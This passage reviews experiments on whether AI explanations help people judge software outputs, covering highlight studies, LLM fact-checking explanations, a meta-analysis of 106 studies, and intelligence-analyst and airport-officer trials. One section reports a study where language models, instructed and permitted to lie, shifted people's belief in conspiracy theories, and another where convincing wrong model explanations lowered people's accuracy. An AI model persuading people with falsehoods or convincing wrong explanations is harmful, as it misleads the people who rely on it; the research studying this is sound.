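Adding highlights to the label raised accuracy by more than ten points. This is weaker evidence for explanations than it looks, because people could get the same benefit by agreeing more often with the software, which was right 87% of the time, far more often than they were. Participants with highlights agreed with 78.7% of the labels. Someone who accepted that share of labels at random would be right 71.2% of the time (0.87 × 0.787 + 0.13 × 0.213), 1.3 points below the participants' actual accuracy.

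Lai and Tan also tried highlighting random words. Participants then agreed with 73.4% of the labels, significantly more than when they saw the label alone. The real highlights had a larger effect, so their content influenced people, but part of the effect came from the mere presence of highlights.

Without the label, highlights helped only slightly. The improvement may also have depended on the three practice reviews that participants saw first. One was a fake with many highlighted uses of "my", and a participant described looking for the same pattern in later reviews.

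### When people and software are equally accurate

People can't easily improve on software that is much better than they are, so Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the software were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers recruited 1,626 crowd workers and, after screening, had about 100 for each kind of help on each task.

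The software used LIME to highlight influential words in the reviews. No automatic method could explain the logic questions well enough, so the researchers wrote short explanations based on a test-preparation book. Every group that had help from the software also saw how confident the software was. Participants learned after each answer whether they were right, and earned a bonus for beating the software.

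On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the software 84%. People who saw the software's label and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlights explaining the label were right 88% of the time. In all three tasks, people working with the software were more accurate than people or the software alone, but adding explanations to the confidence did not improve accuracy significantly.

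The averages again combined opposite effects. Explaining the software's label tended to make people more accurate when the label was right. When it was wrong, the explanations made people less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions, but about 5% more accurate on book reviews. Most people could spot the software's mistakes on book reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing these obvious errors taught participants to be more careful.

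They also tried an adaptive explanation, which highlighted evidence only for the software's chosen label when its confidence was above about 89%, and for both labels otherwise. People agreed less often with the doubtful labels, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. One reason is that 18 of the 25 doubtful labels for each kind of review were correct, so a participant who became more sceptical in general would reject many correct labels along with the wrong ones.

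One of the researchers also picked out the most convincing phrases in the reviews by hand, but participants did no better with these than with LIME's highlights. On beer reviews, however, 70% of people who saw the hand-picked adaptive explanations called the software's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Highlights show which words matter but leave the reader to work out why, whereas a language model can write out a complete argument. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested whether such arguments help people check facts. They recruited 80 crowd workers, 16 for each of five kinds of help. Each worker judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to check, and half of the 20 were false.

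One group saw only the claims, another saw ten relevant passages from Wikipedia, and another saw a short explanation by GPT-3.5 Turbo that included its verdict. The model had received the same passages. The table divides the claims by whether the model's verdict was right, even for the groups that didn't see it.

| Help given | All claims | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong | Minutes per claim |
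|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% | Not given |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| Model's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

On average, people who read the explanations decided as well as people who read the passages, and took less than half the time. But when the model was wrong, people who read its explanation did much worse than people with no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many said the explanations looked convincing, especially when they quoted the passages, or that they trusted the model because they knew nothing about the subject.

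The model alone was right on 78% of the claims, so once again people who had read its explanations did slightly worse than the model.

Whether explanations or passages help more depends on how often the model is right. If the rates in the table stayed the same, people would be more accurate with explanations than with passages only when the model was right more than about 70% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 78% of the time with the passages in its prompt and 59.5% without them. An agency that used it without source documents would therefore probably do better to give people the documents than the model's explanations.

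Newer models make fewer mistakes, which should raise the average, but people may not notice the mistakes that remain. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* gives some reason to doubt that they will. In four experiments, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie.

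Several frontier models substantially changed people's belief in conspiracy theories, whether they argued for or against them, and arguing against them was not consistently more effective. People whose model argued for the conspiracy found the model more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than people whose model argued against it. But arguments against the theories produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments.

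These were attempts to persuade, not explanations of a classifier's output, but the result still matters to the investigator. It means that how informative she finds a model's explanation is a poor guide to whether the model's answer is right.

### What 106 experiments have in common

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a small correction for sample size.

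| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 |

AI therefore usually helped people, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The last two rows suggest that whether the combination does better depends on whether people or AI are more accurate alone. In one study, AI alone was right 73% of the time when detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. On photographs of birds, AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and the two together 90%.

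Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the software is wrong. If they are right, software should help the investigator most with questions she could answer fairly well herself, such as whether a plan to move goods makes commercial sense. She is less likely to notice when the software misidentifies a voice.

Whether the AI gave explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference to the results. The researchers suggest that the field should focus less on both. This suggestion goes a little too far, because their analysis grouped highlights, written reasons and other explanations together, so the effects of a useful kind and a harmful kind could cancel out. The results also varied greatly between experiments, and most of that variation remains unexplained.

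### READIT, a trial with intelligence analysts

Crowd workers reading hotel reviews do a very different task from intelligence analysts. *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2023) includes the trial closest to intelligence work. It tested READIT, the Reporting Assistant for Defense and Intelligence Tasks, which summarises documents and groups them by topic. The researchers built two versions of READIT using MAST, the rating scale based on the standards for American intelligence reports.

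The basic version had summaries, a chart of how similar the topics were, and a timeline. The fuller version added the original documents, a bubble chart of topic clusters, more ways to sort and filter, and a page about the data and the technology. Cohen and colleagues compare the basic version to a black box.

Twenty-five intelligence analysts from the US Department of Homeland Security volunteered. Of the 23 who finished, 11 used the fuller version and 12 used the basic one. They had about an hour to search invented news stories for a terrorist plot in a fictional city called Vastopolis and describe it in a 250-word report. Some of the stories were misleading and pointed to other plausible threats. Four researchers scored the analysts' reports against the true answer.

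| Measure | Fuller version | Basic version | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST rating, from 9 to 36 | 27.8 | 19.9 | Yes |
| General trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.11 | 4.42 | No |
| Trust in the tool's purpose, from 1 to 7 | 4.09 | 2.77 | Yes |
| Credibility | 5.39 | 4.44 | Yes |
| Perceived risk | 2.55 | 3.33 | Borderline |
| Score for the analyst's report | 2.82 | 3.33 | No |

The analysts rated the fuller version much higher, but their reports were no better with it and scored slightly lower on average. Cohen and colleagues found that the analysts also took about ten minutes longer with it, although Salehi and colleagues found no significant difference in response times.

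The trial is too small to show that the extra features were useless. A 95% confidence interval for their effect on the report score, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from a loss of about two points to a gain of about one. The fuller version also differed in so many ways that a helpful feature could have offset a harmful one. The researchers suspect that some analysts took the largest bubbles for the most important topics, when size showed how normal a topic was. That mistake would lead an analyst searching for something unusual to the most normal topics.

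READIT may also have given the analysts few errors to catch, because the researchers had improved the software's summaries by hand. A trial with known mistakes in some summaries would better test whether access to the originals helps. It should also include analysts working without the tool, which this study did not.

The same researchers ran a larger trial with airport security officers and a tool called Facewise, which compares two photographs and gives a recommendation on whether they show the same person. They analysed results from 146 officers. Half used a basic version, and half used one that added confidence scores and details about the software. Each officer judged 80 pairs of faces.

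Officers with the fuller version reported more trust on one of two questionnaires and took two seconds longer per pair. They were right 77% of the time, compared with 75% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The software was right roughly 78% of the time overall (about 60% on difficult pairs and more than 95% on easy ones), so neither group clearly improved on it.

Both trials support Cohen and colleagues' warning that features based on MAST may raise trust without improving results. If an agency had chosen between the two versions of READIT by asking analysts which they trusted more, it would have picked the fuller version, with no evidence that it led to better reports.

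### How little this says about speech

All these trials used text or photographs. In the closest experiments with speech, Kuhn and colleagues studied marking doubtful words, and Paissan and colleagues studied audible explanations. Neither group tested whether an explanation helps a listener judge if a speech classifier is right.

The results for text may not carry over to speech. A reader can compare a highlighted word with the sentence around it in a second or two, while a listener has to play the recording and remember what she heard. Attributions for speaker identity also change from one training run to the next. A customs agency should therefore run its own trial before relying on such explanations, using both recordings the classifier got right and recordings it got wrong.

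### Giving people something to check

These results may be weak because researchers have tested the wrong kind of explanation. A highlight gives readers a reason to believe a label but often no way to check it, whereas they can use a source passage to see that the label is wrong.

The fact-checking trial partly supports this. When the model misjudged a claim, people shown Wikipedia passages were right 54% of the time, compared with 35% for people shown the model's explanation. But 54% is barely better than guessing, and reading the passages took two and a half times as long. For almost a fifth of the claims, the ten passages did not contain all the evidence needed.

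Si and colleagues showed another group both the passages and the explanation, with citations linking the two. This reduced over-reliance (accepting wrong outputs), but people were no more accurate than with the passages alone.

A fifth group saw two explanations side by side, one supporting the claim and one opposing it. This also reduced over-reliance, but accuracy was again no better than with the passages. Part of the problem is that a language model will generate arguments for a false position when prompted. For the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons, the model's opposing explanation was that Neptune has 14 moons and that this contradicted the claim.

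Source passages help only people who can understand them. The investigator doesn't speak Russian, so even with a button that plays the disputed date, she needs a linguist to check it. If no linguist is available, she may rely on the software's explanation as heavily as the crowd workers did.

### Deciding before seeing the label

People might rely less on a label if they had to reach their own conclusion first. In Facewise, officers decided whether two faces matched before they saw the software's recommendation, and could then change their answer. Salehi and colleagues chose this order because it had improved accuracy in an earlier experiment of theirs. Both versions of Facewise used this order, so the trial with security officers can't show how much it helped.

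The method is hard to combine with triage. The investigator can't form her own view of 432 calls before seeing the ranking, because the ranking is meant to spare her from reading them all. She could do it for the top fifty, but she would already know that they had ranked highly. Her agency could hide the scores, shuffle those fifty and mix in some calls from lower down the list. The lower-ranked calls would also give the agency a rough measure of what the classifier misses.

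### Training and feedback

People may also need to learn how to use an explanation. Lai and Tan recommend tutorials that teach the patterns behind the highlights, since their participants seemed to find these patterns hard to interpret without examples. They didn't test such tutorials.

They did test a simpler change in wording. Some participants were falsely told that the software was only about 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss. They still agreed with the software more than participants who were told nothing about its accuracy. When the statement also said the software was "correct 5 out of 10 times", agreement fell by about 10% and was no longer significantly different from that of participants given no accuracy statement. The agency could easily apply this by telling the investigator that 18 of every 517 flagged calls turn out to matter, instead of giving a precision of 3.5%.

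Feedback probably matters as much as wording. Bansal and colleagues told people after each answer whether it was right, so participants could learn when the software failed. Intelligence analysts seldom get such feedback, but an agency could provide it by giving them old cases with known answers, including some that the software got wrong.

### Experts instead of crowd workers

Crowd workers have little at stake and often know nothing about the subject. Experts might make better use of explanations because they can tell when a reason makes no sense. In the machine translation trial, highlights helped professional translators correct more of the serious errors that researchers had planted.

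The other evidence is less encouraging. In the combined analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, the type of participant made no significant difference to how well people and AI worked together. The intelligence analysts and security officers were professionals doing tasks close to their own jobs, but the extra information didn't clearly help either group.

Expertise may matter mainly because it makes people more accurate. An expert who is more accurate than the software at a task can correct it, as people did with the bird photographs, but professional experience may not protect a less accurate expert from a convincing mistake. Investigators' accuracy without the software is therefore worth measuring before anyone designs explanations for them.

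Dividing the work between people and software might help more than explaining the software's answers. In over 95% of the human–AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, the software gave its answer and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and software separate parts of the task. Their average result was +0.22, but with so few experiments it could easily be due to chance. In the customs case, the software could search all 432 calls for possible mentions of containers and leave the linguist to decide what the callers meant.

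### Language models as judges of explanations

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have asked whether language models could evaluate explanations instead. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) give a language model an explanation of a prediction, such as a SHAP chart for a tumour that a classifier labelled benign. They tell the model to take the role of a developer, data scientist, manager or ordinary user. The model then rates the explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, faithfulness and whether it encourages the right amount of trust.

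The model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.693 with people's ratings, which is fairly strong but leaves about half the variation in the rankings unaccounted for. The explanations concerned tables of data, so the result doesn't show how well a model would judge highlights in a transcript or recording.

A more basic problem is that even the faithfulness ratings measure plausibility. The judging model receives the explanation, the prediction and some background, but it doesn't run the classifier to test what changes the output. Agreement with human ratings doesn't fix this, since analysts rated the fuller version of READIT more highly but didn't write better reports with it.

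Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues describe a method that could save an agency some time by weeding out confusing or badly labelled charts, so that investigators need to test only the remaining designs. The team doesn't present it as a direct substitute for human assessment.
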